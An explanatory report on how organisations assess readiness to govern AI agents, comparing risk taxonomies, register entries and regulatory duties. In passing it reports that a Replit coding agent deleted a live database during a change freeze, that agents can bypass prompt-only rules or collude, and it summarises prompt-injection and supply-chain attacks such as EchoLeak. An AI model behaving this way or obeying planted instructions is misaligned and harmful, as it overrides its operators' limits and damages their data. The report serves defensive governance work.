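# How organisations assess their readiness to govern AI agents

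## AI agents, enterprise risk and the meaning of readiness

An AI agent is a system, built on a generative model, that plans and uses tools over several steps to reach a goal a user has set. An agent can update a customer database, send an email or make a payment, whereas a chatbot replies with text. Organisations already use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work, and each use gives software some of the access that employees have. To assess its readiness to govern agents, an organisation checks who is accountable for what they do with that access, what limits apply to them, and how soon someone would notice a mistake. The terms used in these assessments come partly from agent engineering and partly from corporate risk management.

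### What an agent is made of

Experts have no agreed definition of an agent, and some software agents run on fixed rules without a language model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a useful description of generative agents that lists eight components.

An AI agent's model, usually a large language model, interprets requests and chooses what to do next. Developers set its role and limits with instructions in ordinary language, and they may add a memory that holds information from earlier sessions or outside sources. The model plans by turning a goal into a series of steps. Tools let the agent act on other systems, for example by writing to a file or executing a transaction, and one agent can call another as a tool. Protocols standardise these connections. The Model Context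 Protocol links agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol links agents to each other. Controls restrict the agent through access limits, automated guardrails and steps that need a person's approval, and logs record its actions.

How developers put these parts together determines an agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, without set steps or human approval. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software-engineering agent at four settings.

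| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any one of them; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features and fixes on its own |

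All four could use the same model. An agent that can read every file without asking, but cannot change any, may reach a wrong diagnosis but cannot break the code. An agent that changes files with approval at each step can break the code whenever the approver stops paying attention. IMDA warns that constant requests for approval lead to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of trusting a system because it has worked so far. Removing a permission therefore gives stronger protection than adding an approver. In guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA also advises organisations to enforce approvals in the surrounding system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

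The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to the range of actions it can take. A computer-use agent, for example, has one main tool, a computer with a browser, but can use it to do almost anything a person can do at a screen.

### How organisations manage risk

Companies assessed risk long before they had AI agents, and their methods are broadly similar. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes them in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). Staff identify events that could affect the organisation's objectives, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, rank the risks, choose responses and continue to monitor the risks. They record the results in a risk register, a table with one row per risk. Each row names a risk owner, who is accountable for keeping that risk within the organisation's requirements.

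In a sample risk register from NIST, exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact. The loss of a portable workstation holding digital designs has a likelihood of 0.8 and an impact of 0.7. This gives a moderate exposure of 56%, and the organisation plans to spend $275,000 on disk encryption, remote tracking and backups. The theft of a PC from the reception area is almost as likely, at 0.75, but its impact is only 0.1. The organisation accepts that exposure of 7.5% and spends nothing. It could also transfer a risk, for instance by buying insurance, or avoid it by giving up the activity. The likelihood and impact figures are estimates, and for a technology with a short history of losses they rest largely on judgement.

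Encryption and backups are controls, measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. Risk managers use the word more broadly than engineers do, to include staff training as well as an agent's access limits. Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Encrypting the workstation lowers the residual risk by making its loss less harmful, though no less likely. Hardly any organisation starts without controls, so NIST mostly refers to "current risk", which already reflects some management action.

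An organisation's leaders decide how much residual risk is acceptable when they set its risk appetite. Appetite statements are broad, so managers need narrower rules to work with. In NIST's example, leaders want email to be available for the large majority of the day, and the working rule is that email must not fail for more than five minutes during core hours. For an agent, the working rule might be a limit on the payments it can make without approval.

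Most large organisations divide this work using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Business and engineering teams are the first line, and they own the risk and run the controls. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they advise and challenge those teams. Internal audit is the third line and checks both, independently of management. The current version of the model is in the IIA's *Statements of Position* and replaced an earlier paper on 8 July 2026. In the earlier paper, the IIA stressed that the lines describe roles rather than departments, and that one team or even one person may hold roles in both the first and second lines.

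In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance writer Norman Marks objects that the 2026 wording of the second line is so broad that it is hard to tell who belongs in it. His example is information security, which both operates controls and advises on them. The objection applies to AI agents because a security team that sets an agent's permissions and then judges whether they are tight enough is reviewing its own work.

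### Assumptions that agents strain

In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) argues that these methods were built for software with deterministic behaviour, discrete and visible changes, and a clear owner for every component, and that agents violate all three assumptions. Iyer's scores for how badly existing practice copes come from a model of hypothetical teams, not real ones, so the public incidents Iyer collects are better evidence.

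Ordinary software follows its code, errors included, so testers can usually reproduce the faults they find. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents built on language models can produce different outputs from identical messages. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave on the next run. Agents can also disobey clear instructions. In July 2025, during an explicit freeze on changes, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database, which it evidently still had the access to do.

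A model's behaviour can also change between releases. Iyer cites researchers who measured changes in the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, when the company was not open about its updates. Each row in a risk register holds an estimate made on a particular date, and if a supplier changes the model without notice, nothing prompts the risk owner to revise the estimate.

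Traditional controls also assume that a person initiates each action. When an employee clicks "pay", for example, the system logs who did it. An agent may take dozens of steps after a single request, and the instruction behind a given step may have come from an outsider. EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let an attacker extract a user's data by planting instructions in content the assistant would read, without the user clicking on anything. The organisation is still responsible for what its agent does. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024.

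A further assumption is that faults spread slowly enough for someone to catch them. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that hallucinates an inventory figure, causing later steps to order too much or too little stock. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, and its industry partners designed safeguards for agents that act faster than people can practically oversee. Automated checkpoints verify and record an agent's proposed action before it goes ahead.

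The risks of AI agents are less new than Iyer's argument suggests. Of the six incidents in Iyer's table, only the Replit case clearly involves an agent carrying out a multi-step task. Another is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no generative model. Its automated system treated averaged income as actual income and raised about $1.76 billion in unlawful debts. IMDA takes the more moderate view that the risks are familiar from software and language models but show up differently in agents. On that view, an organisation can keep its risk register and three lines model if it reviews entries more often and relies less on a person being present at each step.

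### Readiness and the three units of assessment

Readiness is an organisation's capacity to govern the agents it runs or plans to run, at a given time and for a given level of autonomy. It can change the week after an assessment if a supplier changes the model or a colleague adds a tool. It also depends on autonomy, so a company can easily be ready to govern an agent that drafts payments for a clerk but not one that pays suppliers by itself. The drafting agent requires a clerk who checks the drafts carefully, while the paying agent requires enforced limits, live monitoring, and a way to stop it and recover the money.

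Some authors use "readiness" to describe the agent instead. *CAGE-1* (2026), a proposed evaluation scheme, defines five "deployment readiness levels", from an experimental agent confined to a sandbox to one that executes approved workflows under continuous monitoring. It advises most enterprises to begin with agents that only retrieve and summarise information or that wait for approval before acting. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) treats production readiness as a single decision about whether to release an agent, based on test results, legal compliance and the organisation's arrangements for ownership, monitoring and audit. Because the term has several meanings, it helps to check what the assessors judged before interpreting a readiness score.

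| What assessors judge | Question | What makes the result out of date |
|---|---|---|
| One use of an agent | How much harm could this agent do in this job, and how likely is it? | A change in the job, the tools, the data or the permissions |
| One released agent | Does this version have working safeguards, and how strong is the evidence? | A new version, or a change in the model behind it |
| The organisation | Can these people and procedures govern agents at this level of autonomy? | New kinds of agent, more autonomy, or changes in staff and procedures |

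A use-case rating starts from the work the agent will do. The factors in the IMDA framework include how much error the work can tolerate, how sensitive the data is and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores internally built agents on twelve dimensions, including "blast radius", which ranges from a single user to the whole enterprise or the public. A high rating means that a use needs strong controls, but it does not measure whether the agent has them or whether anyone on the staff can operate them.

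*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades how developers built a released agent. It checks 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and places one version of the agent on a scale from 0 to 7 stripes. In a trial on 30 public agent repositories, using only code and documentation, no agent earned more than two stripes, because the higher levels require safety behaviour demonstrated in actual runs. For 12 of the 30, the evidence was too thin to settle a level. A low grade can therefore result from missing evidence as well as missing safeguards. A high grade would be of limited help in deciding whether to deploy an agent, and Naik and colleagues expressly exclude accepting an agent for deployment from the scale's intended uses. If two firms run the same version of an invoice agent, one to summarise invoices and the other to pay them, the agent has the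 same grade in both, but the possible loss is far larger in the firm that lets it pay.

Organisations usually assess their overall readiness with a maturity model, a scale of levels with stated requirements. *The CASE Framework* (2026) criticises the maturity models now available for agents because they measure whether governance activities exist and how widely staff have adopted them, but not whether those activities suit the agents in question. A firm could score well for having a policy, a committee and a weekly human review, even if the weekly review is applied to an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour. Conversely, a well-built agent in a low-risk job can go wrong for months if nobody at the firm reads the logs.

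### Where the frameworks came from

General frameworks for AI risk came first. Singapore introduced a model governance framework for AI in 2020. NIST followed in 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, which has the four functions of govern, map, measure and manage. In the same year, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI against which organisations can seek certification. Iyer observes that these documents set out what an organisation must achieve, but not how an engineering team should assign ownership or decide when to roll a system back. They cover agents, but were written for AI in general.

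Guidance written for agents began to accumulate in late 2025, when the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit security group, listed ten leading security risks for agentic applications. Singapore launched the IMDA framework at Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says agents need separate guidance because they can access sensitive data and change other systems. In February, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues extended the NIST framework to agents in a 67-page profile, as PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* describes.

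Industry wanted something similar from NIST itself. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an agent-specific profile among the most common requests in responses to a NIST consultation. IMDA revised its framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, adding system complexity and the use of outside suppliers to its risk factors. By 7 October the Singapore government was reviewing its frameworks again to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A week later it released a starter kit for testing agents. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026) reports that accounts of agents acting in unintended ways prompted the release.

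## Choosing the categories of risk to assess

An assessor has to decide which problems to look for before judging how likely or serious they are. A published list is the easiest place to start. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes an MIT taxonomy that organises 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. No organisation can check every agent against that many risks, and any shorter list will make some failures easier to miss than others.

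Four lists illustrate the options. IMDA sorts the risks of agents by outcome, and GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, sorts them by source. OWASP's list concentrates on attacks. IBM's AI Risk Atlas covers AI risks broadly and has a group for agents.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of categories matters. An insurer's AI claims agent is clearing out old files. The retention policy tells staff to delete customer records "after seven years", which everyone in the claims department takes to mean seven years after the claim closed. The agent counts from the day the claim opened and deletes several thousand records too early. It has permission to delete records, and no attacker has interfered with it.

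### Sorting by outcome

IMDA lists five types of harmful outcome. Erroneous actions are mistakes, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date or writing flawed code. Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's authority, such as skipping a step that company policy reserves for a person. Biased or unfair actions can affect hiring, grants or the choice of vendors. Data breaches expose or alter sensitive data, when an attacker exploits the agent or the agent fails to recognise the data as sensitive. Disruption to connected systems includes deleting a live codebase and overwhelming an outside service with requests.

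A claims manager could use this list without knowing how the agent works, but the categories overlap. The early deletion is both an erroneous action and a data breach, because IMDA's data breach category covers wrongly modified data as well as leaks. If claims staff cannot work without the records, it is also a disruption. Someone who reads the retention policy as a limit on the agent's authority would also call it unauthorised. Two departments could therefore log the same kind of failure under different headings, and the insurer's leaders would underestimate the size of the problem.

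The bigger weakness is that an outcome gives little indication of what to fix. "Erroneous action" fits the deletion whether the fault lay in the model, the wording of the policy or the permission to delete. IMDA deals with causes separately, by component. In planning, an agent can misinterpret what the user wants or drift from an earlier plan. It can also call a tool that does not exist, or call the right tool with the wrong input, as the claims agent did. A badly chosen connection can expose it to a server with code that steals data. An assessor who takes only the five outcomes from the IMDA framework misses its analysis of causes.

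### Sorting by source

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework (the GovTech capability framework) starts from the causes of risk. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) divides an agentic system into components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. The design covers how agents connect to each other, what access each one has, and how staff monitor them. The capabilities are what the system can do on its own, such as running code, paying a supplier or publishing an official statement.

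Khoo and colleagues prefer to analyse agents by capability rather than by tool because tools are too numerous and varied. Several search products do much the same job, while a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. Rules for any agent that can change files and data would also last longer than rules written for each tool, which would soon be obsolete.

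A risk belongs in the framework's register if it meets three conditions. It must come from one of the elements. It must arise through one of three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. And it must lead to at least one of nine hazards, which include damage to data, unauthorised control of systems, and discriminatory decisions. The draft register contains 46 risks, each with recommended controls at three levels. Level 0 controls are fundamental requirements, Level 1 controls should be adopted or adapted by teams, and Level 2 controls are for high-risk systems.

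The claims agent's deletion matches the register's entries on unintended overwriting or deletion of files or data, insufficient model capability, vague instructions and overly permissive roles, which gives the insurer four places to look for a remedy. For unintended deletion, the recommended controls are to withhold write access unless it is strictly necessary, to require human approval for destructive changes, and to keep old versions or use "soft delete" so that staff can recover what the agent removes. Only the last control is at Level 0, the minimum, so an insurer that met only that level could recover the records but would not have prevented the agent from deleting them.

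An assessor learns much less about the customers from this scheme. Its hazards are mostly technical, and the entry doesn't prompt the assessor to ask whether any of the deleted files concerned an ongoing dispute. The assessor considers this only later, when scoring the impact for the particular organisation on a five-point scale.

Khoo and colleagues advise organisations to keep only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps speculative risks out of the register, but it also excludes failures that nobody has documented yet, which is a real drawback with a technology this new. Organisations then set minimum scores for impact and likelihood and treat only the risks that reach both. In a worked example, a hypothetical research agent had 38 applicable risks, of which 10 passed the thresholds and called for 17 controls. A hypothetical coding agent had 48 applicable risks,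 of which 25 passed, partly because its owner had set a lower threshold. The published register has only 46 entries, so the examples evidently used a longer version. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated the framework empirically, so these counts only illustrate how the procedure works.

### Sorting by attack

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications comes from security specialists. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) briefly defines the ten categories. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), linked six of them to named incidents or demonstrated attacks.

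| Category | What happens | Example named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Planted text turns the agent towards an attacker's aim | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in harmful ways | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with more authority than it should have | None |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A poisoned tool, model or outside agent changes its behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
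| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory distorts later work | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | None |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | None |
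| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts independently | Replit |

The 2025 edition of OWASP's report on the state of agentic security catalogued plausible threats, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The 2026 edition, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, ties nearly every risk category to published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports. In March 2026, attackers placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models. The backdoor stayed online for three hours, during which the package had nearly 47,000 downloads. The makers of another tool, postmark-mcp, released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that sent users' data elsewhere.

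OWASP connects six of its ten categories to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell commands from data. An assessor who treats the six categories as separate risks may therefore count one weakness six times.

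This record is good evidence that the attacks are possible, but weaker evidence of how often they harm an ordinary company. A published vulnerability may have had no victim. The data also leans towards coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. Some of the incidents OWASP collects do not involve a victim's own agent. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* picks out a breach of Mexican government agencies as one of the most significant cases in OWASP's quarterly round-up (2026), which covers 1 January to 11 April. The attackers in that breach used Claude and ChatGPT to automate their own work. Such attacks are a reason for any organisation to improve its defences, whether or not it runs agents.

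The claims agent's mistake is hard to place in the OWASP list. Sotiropoulos illustrates tool misuse with an almost identical event, in which an agent treats valid records as "old" and deletes them, but there an attacker supplied the misleading input. The rogue-agent category includes the Replit deletion, which had no attacker, but miscounting a date once does not make an agent rogue. A security team working strictly from the list could therefore overlook the mistake. However, the team would notice that an outsider could trigger the same deletion on purpose by hiding an instruction in a claim document, which a claims manager might miss.

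IMDA recommends supplementing a list of risks with threat modelling, in which staff work out the specific steps an attacker could take against their own system. One method, taint tracing, follows untrusted data through each workflow to see where it could end up. Khoo and colleagues object that this is highly complex for developers with no security training. A company with few security staff could therefore reserve the full exercise for agents that both read outside material and can do serious damage.

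Any list of single risks can miss dangerous combinations. The researcher Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. As Help Net Security explains, one planted instruction can make such an agent collect data and send it out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to work without human approval only if it has no more than two of the three properties. An assessor using a register with one row per capability might accept each property separately and never consider them together. Khoo and colleagues list risks from interacting capabilities among those likely to remain after controls are applied.

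### Using a broad catalogue

IBM's AI Risk Atlas covers AI in general. It groups risks by where they originate: training data, inference (running the model), output, non-technical matters and, more recently, agents. IBM then sorts the risks in each group by dimensions such as accuracy, fairness or explainability, so that users can focus on the ones relevant to them.

The slides in IBM's *Agentic AI* separate new risks from known ones that agents make worse. They list misaligned actions, unsupervised autonomy, redundant actions, "tool choice hallucination" and actions that nobody can trace or explain. The first two fit the claims agent reasonably well, but tool choice hallucination does not, because the agent picked the correct tool and used it on the wrong records. The slides also name harmful and irreversible consequences as a challenge, so the insurer should ask whether it has backups.

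A catalogue this broad helps assessors notice problems that agent-specific lists can omit, such as bias in the data behind a decision, but its size is a drawback. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), which presents the taxonomy, also introduces open-source software that links it to other risk frameworks. In an example from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, that software loaded 556 risks by default in November 2025. They include the claims agent's deletion, probably under several names, but the catalogue does not show that it deserves attention before the others. IBM's software can help assessors identify and prioritise risks for a given use, so the Atlas is more practical as a searchable reference than as a checklist.

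### How well general frameworks cover agents

Many organisations already use a general AI framework, but its categories may not cover the risks of AI agents well. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compares the categories used by Eticas, an AI auditing firm, with 18 outside frameworks. Bias, privacy and security each had close matches in ten or more of the frameworks, while agentic AI had far fewer. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had only weak matches for agentic AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 had none.

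Galdon Clavell and colleagues find that four sources cover agent risks directly: the OWASP list, the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile, the agent standard AIUC-1 and the IBM Atlas. Their own table adds a fifth, AIR 2024, a catalogue of 314 risk types drawn from regulations and company policies. They attribute the gap in coverage elsewhere to timing, because regulators and standards bodies work over several years, while agents came into use in roughly eighteen months.

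Eticas staff matched the categories by hand and regard the results as tentative. The comparison covers 18 frameworks but neither of the Singaporean ones. A missing match means that a framework has no category resembling the Eticas one, not that agents are exempt from the framework. An organisation that copies its risk headings from ISO/IEC 42001 will therefore have to find the agent-specific risks elsewhere.

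Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no single taxonomy serves every purpose, and the example of the claims agent supports this. For most organisations, the GovTech register is the most useful of the four lists to work from, because it gives a way to address each risk. Security staff can then check the result against OWASP's categories, and IMDA's five outcomes make sensible headings for a report to the board.

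### Risks that arise between agents

All four lists apply most easily to one agent at a time. When several agents work together, the system can fail even if each agent does its own job correctly. IMDA added these multi-agent risks to the May 2026 version of its framework, along with agent sprawl (the spread of agents without central management).

IMDA describes three ways in which agents can fail together: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents on the same task interpret the user's intent differently. In conflict, agents have incompatible goals, as when a customer support agent offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Agents can also collude without being instructed to. Pricing agents at rival companies might observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, a pattern that researchers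 have already studied in simpler pricing algorithms.

Faults can also spread from one agent to another. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other defence agents accept the alert and begin shutting down services, which causes an outage. The GovTech register lists cascading errors, intercepted messages and feedback loops in which agents reinforce each other's mistakes.

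An organisation's ability to control failures among interacting agents depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents to a shared platform with agreed rules, and each controls only its own. For example, an insurer can rewrite the instructions of its own fraud-checking agent, but if a repair company's agent sends false invoices, the insurer can only limit what its own agent accepts and rely on the platform's rules for the rest. In open environments, agents deal with unknown counterparties on the internet, with no common authority.

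Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely designed agents to coordinate with each other. Coding tools were the main exception, since they create worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Some tightly limited customer-facing systems combined several agents, but typically one handed the task and its full context to another, and often only one was active at a time. Agents working for different employees could still affect each other through shared documents, calendars or code. A company whose agents rarely coordinate probably needs only a few entries on shared data and handovers in its risk assessment until it connects agents across departments or to other firms.

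### Extending the risk register or building a new one

Once the assessor has chosen the categories, the organisation needs to record the risks, either in its existing risk register or in a separate scheme for agents.

The argument for extending the register is that managing agents has much in common with managing people. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations have long had to coordinate imperfect actors. They do this by giving each role only the permissions it needs, stopping any one person from both initiating and approving an important action, keeping audit trails, and checking suppliers before relying on them. These practices carry over to agents. For example, an insurer that requires a second signature before a junior clerk can delete thousands of files can apply the same rule to the claims agent.

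The argument for a separate scheme is that some familiar safeguards assume a human worker. A clerk who misunderstood the retention policy might delete a few dozen files before a colleague noticed, and other clerks would probably have understood it correctly. An agent can delete thousands in minutes, and twenty copies of it will all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues add that agents may exist only briefly, that the threat of dismissal does not deter them, and that their messages to each other can become unreadable to people. A failure may also come from the system as a whole, leaving no single faulty agent to list in the register.

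These differences mostly change what goes into the register and don't require a different kind of document. Because agents act at machine speed, an assessor should give higher impact scores and include controls that act automatically. The assessor should also estimate the loss from all identical copies of an agent failing together. A separate scheme would make it harder for leaders to compare the risks of agents with the organisation's other risks, and it could split one problem between two teams. Help Net Security reports that OWASP uses the Replit deletion to argue against such a split. An attacker would exploit the same loose permissions that let the coding agent delete a database by mistake, so the same fix would serve both teams.

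For most organisations, extending the existing register is the better choice, provided that some entries cover groups of agents as well as single ones. The case for something separate is stronger when a company's agents deal with other companies' agents, because some of the necessary controls then belong to a platform or a business partner and are hard to assign in an internal register.

### Writing a usable entry

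An entry such as "AI risk: data loss" is of little use because nobody can act on it. A usable entry includes a cause, an event, a consequence, a control and an owner. The first four follow the causal model in Reid and colleagues, in which deployment conditions lead to a failure, which then leads to harm. Preventive controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the harm once it has begun.

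Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that risk lists often mix root causes, mechanisms and harms, for example by placing a lack of diversity in the development team (a root cause) alongside "dataset bias" (a mechanism) and "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm). An insurer could easily do the same with its claims agent by listing excessive permissions, misread policies and lost records separately. It would then have three entries, and perhaps three owners, for one problem.

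| Part | Entry for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Cause | The agent can delete records without approval, and the retention policy does not state when the seven years begin |
| Event | The agent counts from the wrong date and deletes records that the insurer should keep |
| Consequence | Staff cannot settle disputed claims, and the insurer may breach its record-keeping duties |
| Control | Prevention: ordinary code calculates the deletion date, and the agent can only propose deletions. Recovery: deleted records remain recoverable for 90 days, and large batches trigger an alert |
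| Owner | The head of claims |

The cause should be something that the organisation can change. The insurer can do little about language models making mistakes, but it can rewrite the policy or remove a permission this week. The control should be specific enough to test. An auditor can try to delete a record through the agent and then try to restore one, but cannot easily test "appropriate human oversight". Asking a person to approve each deletion would also be a weak control here, since someone faced with several thousand files is unlikely to check every date. Calculating a date needs no judgement, and IMDA notes that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents.

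The owner should be one identifiable person. Reid and colleagues want someone answerable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits placed on it. In this case, that person is the head of claims, who owns the use case, even though engineers will set up the recovery system and the alert.

An attacker could also cause the same deletion by hiding an instruction in a claim document. The insurer can add this to the entry as a second cause with its own preventive control, such as blocking the agent that reads claim documents from accessing the deletion tool. The consequence, the recovery controls and the owner stay the same.

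## What laws, supervisors and standards ask an organisation to show

Outsiders such as regulators, bank examiners, auditors and large customers may also ask to see the insurer's risk register, and the insurer needs to know which of them it can refuse. Some requirements for AI are law. Ignoring supervisory guidance doesn't in itself lead to a fine, but it can affect how a regulator treats a firm. Other documents, such as the IMDA framework, are voluntary. The main laws, guidance and voluntary documents stood as follows in early December 2026.

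| Document | Force | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of organisations that use high-risk systems | Binding, with fines | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |
| AI risk guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Supervisory expectations | From 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk systems, and 7 October 2028 for controls over the AI life cycle |
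| US interagency guidance on model risk | Not enforceable, and excludes agents | Issued 17 April 2026 |
| Examiners' framework of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | A resource for examiners, not a standard for banks | Issued 4 November 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Published in 2023 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, without certification | Published in 2023 |

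### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act separates providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. An organisation that buys an agent is usually a deployer. The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by purpose. Annex III lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

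Annex III also covers the pricing of life and health insurance, but not deleting old files. The claims agent that deleted several thousand records too early is therefore not high-risk under the Act, but a much simpler agent that helps to price health cover is. The deletion could still break other laws, and an insurer that checked only the AI Act would miss a binding duty that already applies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach, which an organisation must normally report within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

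Article 26 sets out most of the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

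Some deployers must also assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers include public bodies, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. Fines for breaching the Article 26 duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU postponed both with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

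The National Law Review warns against treating the delay as a general pause. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency duties, which include labelling deepfakes, have applied since 2 August 2026. New bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December.

The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* goes too far when it argues that the Act fails to consider agents because it predates their widespread use. The harder problem is that the Act sorts systems by intended purpose, and a general-purpose agent's purpose can change quickly. If a manager asks an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants, the company has put the agent to a high-risk use and may count as its provider under Article 25, with much heavier duties. A list of purchased software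 would not show this, so the company needs a record of what its staff use agents for.

### What financial supervisors expect

MAS issued its AI risk guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that this includes agents. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can take a firm's compliance into account when it judges how risky the firm is.

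In Singapore, MAS expects the boards and senior managers of financial institutions to set clear accountabilities and a clear risk appetite (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Institutions also remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or operate (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). An insurer that buys an AI claims agent from a supplier, for example, is still accountable to MAS for it.

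MAS's November 2025 draft gives more detail about the evidence. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, MAS wanted firms to identify where they use AI, keep an accurate inventory of those uses and have a method for assessing the risk of each. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists impact, complexity and reliance as the dimensions of that assessment. Firms would then set human oversight, testing, monitoring and other controls in proportion to the assessed risk.

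Firms can start from a risk management toolkit that covers agents, which MAS and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies published in March 2026 (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit*, 2026). Its handbook has 17 considerations, which according to the law firm Linklaters include adding AI risks to the existing enterprise risk framework and tightening contracts with suppliers. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents. Until then, each firm has to decide for itself what counts as human oversight of an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour.

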